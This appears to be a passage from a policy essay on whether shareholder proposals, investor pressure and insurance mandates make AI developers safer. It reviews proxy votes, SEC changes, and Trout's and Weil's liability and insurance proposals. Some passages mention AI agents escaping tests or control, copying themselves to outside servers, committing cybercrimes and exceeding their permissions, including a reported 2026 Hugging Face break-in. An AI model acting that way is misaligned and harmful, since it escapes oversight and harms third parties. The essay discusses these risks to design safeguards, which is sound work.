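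Support for AI proposals fell over time, and founder control doesn't explain why. Across Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, Glass Lewis puts average support at 21.4% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, though the mix of proposals changed, which makes the averages hard to compare. At Microsoft, where founders have no special votes, support for a request for a report on AI data also fell, from 36.2% in its *Form 8-K* (2024) to 13.4% in its published results (2025). The wording of that request may have changed. Support for a Microsoft report on data operations in places with poor human rights records fell much less over the same year, from 32.0% to 27.5%. At Alphabet and Meta, support for the AI data report was almost the same in 2025 and 2026.

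None of the proposals in the table covered the likelihood of a large accident or the results of safety tests. The AI data proposal at Meta covered risks to the company and "to public welfare" from the improper use of outside data, according to PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. Another Meta proposal, described in PRI's *Board Oversight of Data Protection Assessment*, concerned the use of chatbot conversations to personalise advertising. Even a majority vote for such reports would be little evidence of how likely investors thought a catastrophe was.

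The clearest change at any of these companies was Alphabet's creation of a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, which may have had little to do with an AI vote. Alphabet had agreed earlier that year to set up such a committee to settle a shareholder lawsuit over its antitrust compliance. It cited the committee when opposing the proposal on audit committee oversight, and the data vendor's analysis credits that proposal with prompting the company to act before the vote. The lawsuit is the better explanation, although the committee could still end up overseeing AI.

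### Fewer resolutions reach a vote

In November 2025 the SEC's staff largely stopped judging whether companies could leave particular shareholder proposals off the ballot. Shareholders submitted about 789 proposals to American companies in 2026, down from 951, according to *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals in 2025, and four still reached the ballot. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none reached the ballot. AI was among the subjects of those seven, according to *Resolution Rejections* (Grogan-Fenn, 2026).

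The SEC went further in September 2026 and proposed to abolish the rule. It argued that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority and intrudes on state law (SEC, 2026). If the SEC adopts the change, a company will have to print proposals only if state law or its own charter or bylaws require it. Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027, according to Holloway (2026).

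The SEC also wants to end a type of public notice that investors use to argue for their proposals. One such notice, Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), supports a proposal about whether customers, including militaries, misuse Microsoft's AI and cloud services to violate human rights. The proposal is on the ballot for Microsoft's meeting on December 8, 2026, and the investors behind it hold more than $300 million of the company's shares. Without these notices, outsiders would find it harder to learn what investors had asked a company and why they found its answers inadequate.

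### What large investors say and how they vote

Norway's sovereign wealth fund has one of the more explicit policies on AI. In *Responsible artificial intelligence*, its chief executive, Tangen, and its head of governance, Smith Ihenacho, warn of "severe and uncharted risks" to companies and the people they affect. The fund voted with the board on 94% of all resolutions in 2025, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Long-term value*, but that figure includes thousands of routine votes, so it does not show that the fund ignored its AI policy. Before Microsoft's 2025 meeting, the fund announced that it would vote against the board and for the report on data operations in places with poor human rights records.

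The British pension fund Railpen and the asset manager L&G have also published detailed expectations on AI, according to *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026). The report finds that public pension funds in the United States are more active than asset managers. San Francisco's and Vermont's funds are adding language on boards' responsibility for AI to their voting policies, and California's teachers' fund has discussed AI's effects on workers and the climate with selected companies. The largest asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, have pulled back from putting this kind of pressure on companies over climate, according to Exame's *Acionistas cobram explicações de gigantes de tecnologia sobre IA e clima* (2026).

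Glass Lewis may recommend voting against directors if poor oversight of AI has materially harmed shareholders. This policy applies only after a failure has happened, and only if shareholders have lost money. Glass Lewis observes in its review of the 2026 votes that investors are reluctant to override a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and offers a sensible solution.

That reluctance helps to explain the low support for the Alphabet proposal on audit committee oversight. PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* reports that the proposal's supporters pointed to companies, including Microsoft and Cisco, that had assigned AI oversight to a board committee. But an investor could want the board to oversee AI and still vote no, because Alphabet had just created a risk committee. To compare investors' policies with their conduct properly,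 a researcher would need each investor's votes on each AI proposal. Much of this comparison is possible because American funds must publish their votes every year.

### Pressure for and against caution at frontier developers

OpenAI has no public shareholders who could file resolutions. Its investors negotiate their rights when they provide money, and those rights can include regular financial reports, a board seat or a veto over certain decisions. Outsiders learn these terms only if someone makes them public.

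The best-known condition that investors have placed on an AI company concerned its corporate structure, not safety. SoftBank agreed in 2025 to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but the amount could fall to $20 billion if the company did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI restructured in October. Its nonprofit foundation kept the right to appoint the directors, while investors received ordinary shares in place of rights to capped profits. This shows that investors can change a frontier developer's structure when it needs their money. They could use the same power to demand independent safety tests, but they had a more direct reason to want the profit cap removed, because it limited their returns.

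Investors had also intervened in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft and other backers pressed for his return, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The board said it had dismissed him for a lack of candour, so the dispute was not simply about how much risk to take. Still, it showed that directors may be unable to use their formal power to overrule investors.

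Anthropic has a different safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the company described it in 2023, the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and gain the power to choose a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. Neither investors who want faster releases nor pension funds that want more caution can therefore simply replace the board, and the pension funds have to rely on the trustees to share their concerns. However, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

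Founder control at Alphabet and Meta has a similar effect. Whether it makes the company safer depends on the founder, who can delay a profitable product without fear of losing a vote, or release a dangerous one over the objections of most other shareholders.

Anthropic's listing gives its new shareholders some rights, but they can't file shareholder proposals immediately. Rule 14a-8 requires an investor to have held at least $25,000 of shares for one year, or smaller amounts for two or three years, so people who first bought shares in November 2026 can't file a proposal until November 2027, if the rule still exists. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic also has to balance profit against its stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, shareholders who together hold at least $2 million of a listed public benefit corporation's shares can sue if it fails to do this.

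Investors who resist caution may still care about harm, since a delay can cost pension savers money and may only move customers to a less careful rival. But limited liability gives shareholders less reason than the public to worry about the largest accidents, so their combined pressure could easily favour speed.

### Does investor pressure change conduct?

According to Exame, Kelly Poole of As You Sow, a group behind the data centre proposals, told Bloomberg that the percentage of votes a proposal receives matters less than the chance it gives investors to signal concern. She may be right, but groups that file losing proposals have an incentive to play down the results.

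Private engagement sometimes succeeds. Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li studied 2,152 environmental, social and governance engagements by one large asset manager with 613 American companies between 1999 and 2009. The manager recorded success in 18% of them. This figure overstates how often companies changed their operations, because the manager judged its own success and could count a new policy or report.

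Caroline Flammer, Michael Toffel and Kala Viswanathan found that environmental resolutions led companies to disclose more about their climate risks, especially when institutional investors filed them. A campaign that New York City's pension funds began in 2014 provides better evidence about conduct. The funds asked 75 companies, many chosen for their climate record, to let long-term shareholders nominate directors. S. Lakshmi Naaraayanan, Kunal Sachdeva and Varun Sharma found that the targeted companies' plants later reduced toxic releases and greenhouse gas emissions. The funds did not choose companies at random, so other differences between the targeted companies and the rest could explain part of the reduction. The proposals also threatened directors' seats, which may have worried managers more than a request for a report would.

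The New York study was possible because American plants have to report their toxic releases to the government in a standard form. AI developers have no equivalent measure of how dangerous their systems are, so a company could respond to investors with a longer safety report and change nothing else. Investors could instead ask for the same figures every year, such as how often agents exceeded their permissions, how many of these incidents the company found before release, and how long it took to fix the cause. Someone outside the company would need to check these figures, because a company that looked less carefully for incidents would report fewer of them.

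## Whether insurance makes firms safer, and which rules would make its prices more informative

An investor can ask an AI company how often its agents exceed their permissions, and an insurer can require its own engineers to check before it sells the company a policy. But a firm also has less to lose from accidents when its insurer pays for them, a problem called moral hazard. Scholars have argued for years about whether moral hazard usually outweighs the effect of insurers' checks.

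### The case for insurers as regulators

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the best-known case for insurers, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers can often regulate safety better than governments, because insurers have better information and competition pushes them to use it. A government agency usually has to decide whether everyone must adopt a safety measure, while an insurer can offer a discount equal to the claims it expects the measure to prevent and let each customer decide. If a safeguard would reduce expected claims by $3 million a year, a firm that can run it for $1 million will adopt it, and a firm that would have to spend $5 million won't.

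In *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, Baker and Swedloff list seven ways liability insurers regulate: pricing by risk, underwriting, contract design, claims management, loss prevention services, research and education, and dealings with public regulators. Ben-Shahar and Logue give examples of several of these in the Cato Institute version of their article. American car insurers run an institute that crash-tests cars, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. Pollution insurers send engineers to inspect landfills.

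A Michigan state fund used to pay for cleaning up leaks from underground fuel tanks, until a change in the law made tank owners switch to private insurance. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2009), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, found that the switch reduced costly leaks by more than 20%. This prevented over 3,000 leaks in eight years, a benefit of more than $400 million. The private insurers gave owners a financial reason to close or replace leak-prone tanks.

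This is good evidence that private insurance works better than a public fund, but not that it works better than no insurance. Government programmes rarely charge riskier customers more, as Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) note in the published version of the study, so the fund had probably already made owners careless. Owners might have been even more careful without any insurance, because they would have had to pay for their own leaks.

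Judson Boomhower's study of oil and gas producers in Texas, which Trout cites, comes closer to that comparison. Texas began requiring producers to post a bond, which guaranteed payment for environmental damage if they went bankrupt. About 6% of producers left the market at once, mostly small firms that tended to have poor environmental records, and pollution fell sharply. Some of the improvement therefore came from bad firms closing rather than from better practices at the firms that remained.

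A study of American drivers separates these two effects. Some car insurers offer a possible discount to drivers who agree to monitoring. Safer drivers were more likely to accept, but Trout reports that the drivers who accepted also became 30% safer once the insurer began monitoring them.

### The case against

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who also wrote the sceptical papers on AI with Wolff, accept that insurers try to limit losses. But the two think insurers mostly undo some of the carelessness that insurance has caused. A deductible, for example, makes the policyholder more careful than full cover would, but they regard this as having less insurance. They would count an insurer's efforts as regulation only if these made a firm safer than it would have been without any insurance, which they think seldom happens.

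An insurer may not profit from making its customers safer. If it pays for research that prevents accidents, a rival that didn't pay can offer the same customers a lower price. Customers may also buy less insurance once they are safer. Trout adds that courts can hold insurers liable for the safety services they provide, which discourages them from providing any.

Liability insurers can also reduce claims without reducing harm. Shauhin Talesh found that insurers who cover employers against discrimination lawsuits mainly coach them to avoid being sued rather than to treat their workers better. Similarly, cyber insurers' lawyers discouraged written reports on breaches. In a study of car insurance and traffic deaths, Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found strong evidence of moral hazard, where being insured makes people less careful.

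Sometimes insurance spreads a risk that nobody has properly assessed. Before the 2008 financial crisis, specialised insurers guaranteed complex securities built from mortgages. An OECD report quoted in *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* found that the guarantees raised the securities' credit standing and made them more attractive to investors around the world. The insurers then lost heavily, and some needed bailouts. Investors who took a guarantee as proof that an expert had checked the securities would have been wrong. Regulators could make the same mistake about an AI developer that buys a small policy to reassure them.

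Insurance has made firms safer in some cases and less safe in others, so it seems more useful to ask when each happens.

### When insurance reduces harm

In Trout's account, whether insurance makes a firm safer depends partly on how much care the firm took before it was insured. Suppose society would be best off if a developer spent $100 million a year on safety, but the developer spends only $60 million. Once insured, it worries less about accidents and cuts its spending to $50 million. If the insurer's inspections and prices then add $30 million, the developer spends $80 million and is safer than before, which Trout calls a net regulatory effect. If they add only $5 million, it spends $55 million and is less safe than before, a net hazard effect. If the developer already spent the ideal $100 million, insurance could not improve its level of care but could worsen it.

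Insurance therefore has the most potential where firms would otherwise take far too little care. The standard example is a judgment-proof firm, which has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that fines work poorly on small firms, which can escape them by declaring bankruptcy, and that firms ignore rules requiring them to manage their risks. Compulsory insurance can still work, because the firm has to pay a premium every year while it is solvent.

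Trout finds several other reasons why AI developers may take too little care. Safety research is expensive, and rivals can copy the results, so each developer would rather let another pay for it. One company's disaster would damage the whole industry's reputation, but that company would bear only part of the damage. A developer might also count on a government bailout.

The winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value, which is known as the winner's curse. Similarly, the company that builds the most powerful agents fastest may be the one that most underestimates how dangerous they are. The company would soon discover its mistake if accidents were frequent, but it could go on being wrong for years if the danger is a rare catastrophe.

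How much of this insurers can correct depends, according to Trout, on the policyholder, the risk, the insurer and the market:

- Insurers make more effort with a few large companies than with many small customers. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate amount of attention.
- They struggle with harm that appears decades later, because the firm responsible may no longer exist and the underwriter who set the price has usually moved on.
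- Mutuals have the best record of preventing losses, because their policyholders own them and benefit directly from having fewer accidents. Insurers that specialise in one industry also do well.
- An insurer without competitors keeps more of the benefit of its own safety research.

A monopoly insurer could be harmful under a negligence rule, though. Under that rule, a firm owes damages only if it failed to take reasonable care, and courts often judge this by what the rest of the industry does. An insurer that covered the whole industry could reduce its claims by keeping the industry's standards low. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Strict liability would also make premiums easier to interpret, because they would depend less on whether victims could prove fault.

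### Why Trout focuses on catastrophes that hit outsiders

If a company's coding agent keeps damaging its customers' software, the customers will leave, whether or not they sue. People who have never dealt with the company can't take their business elsewhere, so the threat of a lawsuit matters more when they are the ones harmed. That threat is weakest for the largest accidents, because the damages could exceed what the company owns and because managers find it easy to ignore a kind of accident they have never seen.

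For these reasons, Trout thinks insurers could do the most good with catastrophic accidents that harm third parties. By "catastrophic" he means rare, sudden accidents that cost more than $100 million. One example he gave in 2025 is a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face also began with agents escaping from a test.

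The evidence for this part of Trout's argument is weaker than it looks. He cites studies in which insurance sometimes increased small, frequent pollution but reduced catastrophic pollution. However, his examples of catastrophic pollution include leaks from storage tanks, and he cites the Michigan research. By Yin and colleagues' figures, each leak avoided in Michigan was worth about $130,000, far less than $100 million.

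Novel catastrophes are also the risks insurers know least about, and Trout finds that insurers do badly with dangers they have never considered. He argues that an insurer can still be useful without an accurate price, because it can refuse to cover a company that lacks basic safeguards, such as protection against hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent. Such refusals would help with known weaknesses, but perhaps not with the kind of failure that would cause a catastrophe. He does not estimate the size of any of these effects, so his framework is a guide to where insurance might help rather than evidence that it would.

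### Two ways to make insurance compulsory

Trout doesn't expect developers to buy enough cover voluntarily, or insurers to offer it. He compares two laws that would require it.

| | Weaker mandate | Stronger mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers and companies that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| What it covers | Many kinds of harm, often small and frequent | Named catastrophes |
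| Limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Allowed | Not allowed for the named catastrophes |
| Captives | Allowed | Barred if they insure only their parent |
| Likely insurers | Competing insurers, and the largest developers' captives | One mutual or one compulsory pool |

Under the weaker mandate, insurers would keep prices low to gain market share and collect claims data, and would exclude catastrophes if the law let them. Google and Microsoft would insure themselves through captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover. Trout thinks such a law would do little to reduce harm, though it would speed up the move of AI risk from ordinary policies into separate ones, so businesses would at least know what they were covered for.

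The stronger mandate would require far more cover than any developer is known to have, and insurers are unlikely to sell that much voluntarily. Trout would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, which could return surplus premiums to its members and borrow their engineers, as nuclear insurers have done. If developers refused, the government could threaten to create a joint underwriting association, a pool in which insurers must share a risk that none of them wants. Trout expects the pool to charge more than a mutual and invest less in safety. He would bar captive insurers partly because the largest developers would otherwise insure themselves and leave smaller ones with nobody to buy cover from.

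If five developers formed a mutual and shared losses equally, one claim for the full $2 billion would cost each of them $400 million, which would give them a good reason to inspect one another. But they are also competitors, and they could agree on lenient standards that suited all of them or impose expensive ones on a newcomer.

If neither a mutual nor a pool formed, the law would in effect ban frontier development. Trout calls that "a pyrrhic victory", though people who think the technology is too dangerous to build might be content with it.

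Trout also considers the worry that insurers would lobby to limit developers' liability. A study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found little sign that the insurance lobby had much influence. That is only mildly reassuring, because a mutual insurer owned by AI developers would have richer backers and a more concentrated interest. Another worry is that governments might rely on insurers and never build their own expertise. Trout replies that private rules can prepare the way for public ones, as they did with airbags.

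### What outsiders would learn from each mandate

The weaker mandate would produce many premiums from competing insurers. If the law also required these to be published, outsiders could compare several insurers' opinions of similar firms. But most of the premiums would be for covering ordinary mistakes, and some would be too low because insurers were trying to gain market share. The largest developers, which outsiders most want to know about, would pay premiums to their own captive insurers.

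Under the stronger mandate, a single insurer would inspect every frontier developer and cover all of them on the same terms. If it published its rates, outsiders could compare the developers directly. The insurance would also cover only named catastrophes, so its price would not mix in the risk of copyright suits and chatbot errors.

As with nuclear insurance, though, outsiders would have no competing quotes to help them tell if all the rates were too low. A mutual might charge a low premium only because it planned to collect more from its members after an accident, and a pool of reluctant insurers might charge a very high risk load. Outsiders would learn little from either premium about harm above $2 billion.

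The law could restore some competition by making the mutual, as sole insurer, auction, say, a tenth of each policy to outside reinsurers and publish the result. If the mutual charged 6% and the reinsurers wanted 12% for the same risk, outsiders would know that the reinsurers disagreed with the mutual's price. The reinsurers would have to see the inspection reports too, or they might ask for more simply because they knew less.

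The stronger mandate seems better for learning about AI developers, and the weaker one for learning about companies that use AI. Outsiders wouldn't learn much from either unless the rates were public.

### Damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who co-wrote the report by Trout and colleagues, has a proposal for harm above any limit. After a large enough catastrophe, a court could not collect the damages from anyone. Weil would therefore charge developers earlier, when a smaller accident shows that they had been risking a catastrophe. Courts would do this by adding punitive damages, which go beyond compensation. These normally punish malice or recklessness, but Weil's proposal would not require either.

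Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control and does $50 million of damage, and the court finds that one in 10,000 such escapes would have led to a $5 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from that possibility is $500 million ($5 trillion divided by 10,000). The developer would pay this on top of the $50 million. If it expected one escape every ten years, its expected cost would rise from $5 million to $55 million a year, which would give it a much stronger reason to prevent escapes.

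Weil would also require developers to insure against these damages, so that a small developer could not avoid paying by going bankrupt. The insurer would then have to charge for the chance of a catastrophe, even though it would never have to pay for one, so its premiums would reflect harm above the limit, which they otherwise hardly do.

But nobody knows whether the figure of one in 10,000 is right. If the court believed one in 1,000, the punitive damages would be $5 billion, and if it believed one in 100,000, they would be $50 million. An insurer setting a premium would have to predict which expert a court would believe. The premium would therefore partly reflect how the insurer expected courts to rule, and outsiders couldn't easily separate this from its opinion of the developer.

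Weil's proposal also works only if the problems that could cause a catastrophe cause smaller accidents too. A developer whose systems work perfectly until they fail catastrophically would never pay anything. And a company that could owe $550 million for a $50 million accident would have a strong reason to hide the accident, or at least how close it came to being worse.

American law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation are likely to be constitutional, and the award in the example is exactly ten times. Some states, including California, don't let insurers pay punitive damages, since insurance would weaken the punishment. Trout and colleagues note that scholars disagree about which direction reform should take, because limiting or barring punitive damages would make the remaining liability easier to insure.

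### A government backstop

In 2026 some industry officials called for a US government liability backstop, a promise to pay for losses above a certain amount, according to the Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. Trout and colleagues support a version modelled on nuclear power, in which private insurers pay first, the industry pays next and the government pays last. They argue that the government would probably have to pay for a disaster anyway, so it should agree on conditions beforehand. They also fear that insurers would suddenly withdraw after a disaster, as they did after September 11, 2001. In their worst case, about $100 billion of direct damage could then cost the economy several trillion dollars.

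A free government backstop would hide part of the risk from anyone reading premiums. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance per year of a $5 billion accident, and insurers charge twice the expected loss. Full cover would cost $200 million a year. If the government covers losses above $500 million for free, the developer pays only $20 million a year to insure the first $500 million. Taxpayers take on an expected loss of $90 million a year that isn't reflected in any premium.

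Outsiders could still estimate how likely an accident was, because the rate on line would be 4% in both cases, but they would lose information about how large it could be. If no insurer would sell any cover without a backstop, even the $20 million premium would be new information. A backstop that starts at a high threshold might therefore give outsiders more information than it removes, at least in a market this thin.

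The government could make up for much of the lost information by charging each developer according to its risk and publishing the charge. Governments have a poor record of doing this. The American fund for oil spills gets most of its money from a fixed tax per barrel, so a careful oil company pays as much per barrel as a careless one. Trout and colleagues describe the federal backstop for terrorism as a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. The nuclear scheme, by contrast, has brought the government a modest net revenue.

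The government would find it hard to set a charge by risk, since it has no claims data either. Trout suggests that prediction markets might eventually help, but says they need considerable work first. But unlike private insurers, the government can run classified tests of whether a model helps people build weapons or attack computer networks. If it gave insurers summary scores, as Trout and colleagues propose, premiums would reflect information that no private tester could produce.

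### Executives' insurance and the White House accord

The White House accord on AI controls is voluntary, so breaking it carries no direct legal penalty. David Sacks has suggested that insurers could deny directors' and officers' cover, which would require no new public money. An executive who lost this cover might have to pay damages personally, and that could frighten them more than a fine on a company with over $100 billion in cash.

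An insurer could avoid discouraging staff from reporting safety problems by basing its decision on whether to pay a claim on what managers did after a report. It could promise to pay if they investigated and acted, but refuse if they ignored a serious problem they knew about. Outsiders would still rarely hear about a refusal unless a manager sued the insurer.

The accord does not have the force of a mandate like Trout's. Nor does California's S.B. 53, which requires reports but not insurance.

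### Smaller changes

Several less ambitious measures could also make insurers' prices more informative. Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool their records of AI incidents and governments to require disclosure of severe ones. They also propose a voluntary, anonymous database like the one NASA runs for aviation. They cite as a precedent the Closed Claims Project, which pooled malpractice claims to find out what was going wrong. They credit the resulting medical practices with contributing to a sharp fall in deaths, and say that insurance also became easier to get.

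A public incident database would help outsiders most, since they could read about the incidents directly. If only insurers could see it, the information would reach outsiders through premiums, and those premiums would become less independent of one another.

American regulators and Lloyd's could also collect and publish totals for AI insurance, such as the number of policies, the premiums and the loss ratio. Totals would reveal less than each company's premium, but publishing them would be less likely to meet resistance. If the figures included total limits, anyone could calculate the average rate on line and see whether it was rising. Trout and colleagues also suggest that regulators set a deadline for insurers to end silent cover. Every policy would then have to say whether it covered AI, and the totals would include far more of the risk.

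Audits would help underwriters only if they measured something related to claims. Trout and colleagues recommend detailed standards, accredited auditors and a common schedule for rating AI agents. American home insurance offers a good model. The industry rates how strict each community's building code is and how well officials enforce it, and insurers can use the ratings to set premiums. The ratings are also public, which Ben-Shahar and Logue argue puts pressure on local governments to improve. A similar public rating of AI developers could be more useful to outsiders than a premium, because they would not have to guess the risk load or the policy's limit.

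Catastrophe bonds could add an independent price for AI risk. They are expensive because investors have to put up the whole sum in advance, and Trout and colleagues estimate that such bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover. Investors also know much less than developers about AI systems, so someone would still have to inspect the systems before investors could sensibly price a bond. But if a mutual insured all the frontier developers, even a $50 million bond covering the same accidents would give outsiders a second estimate of the risk. If the bond's spread doubled after an inspection while the mutual left its premiums unchanged, the mutual would have to explain why.
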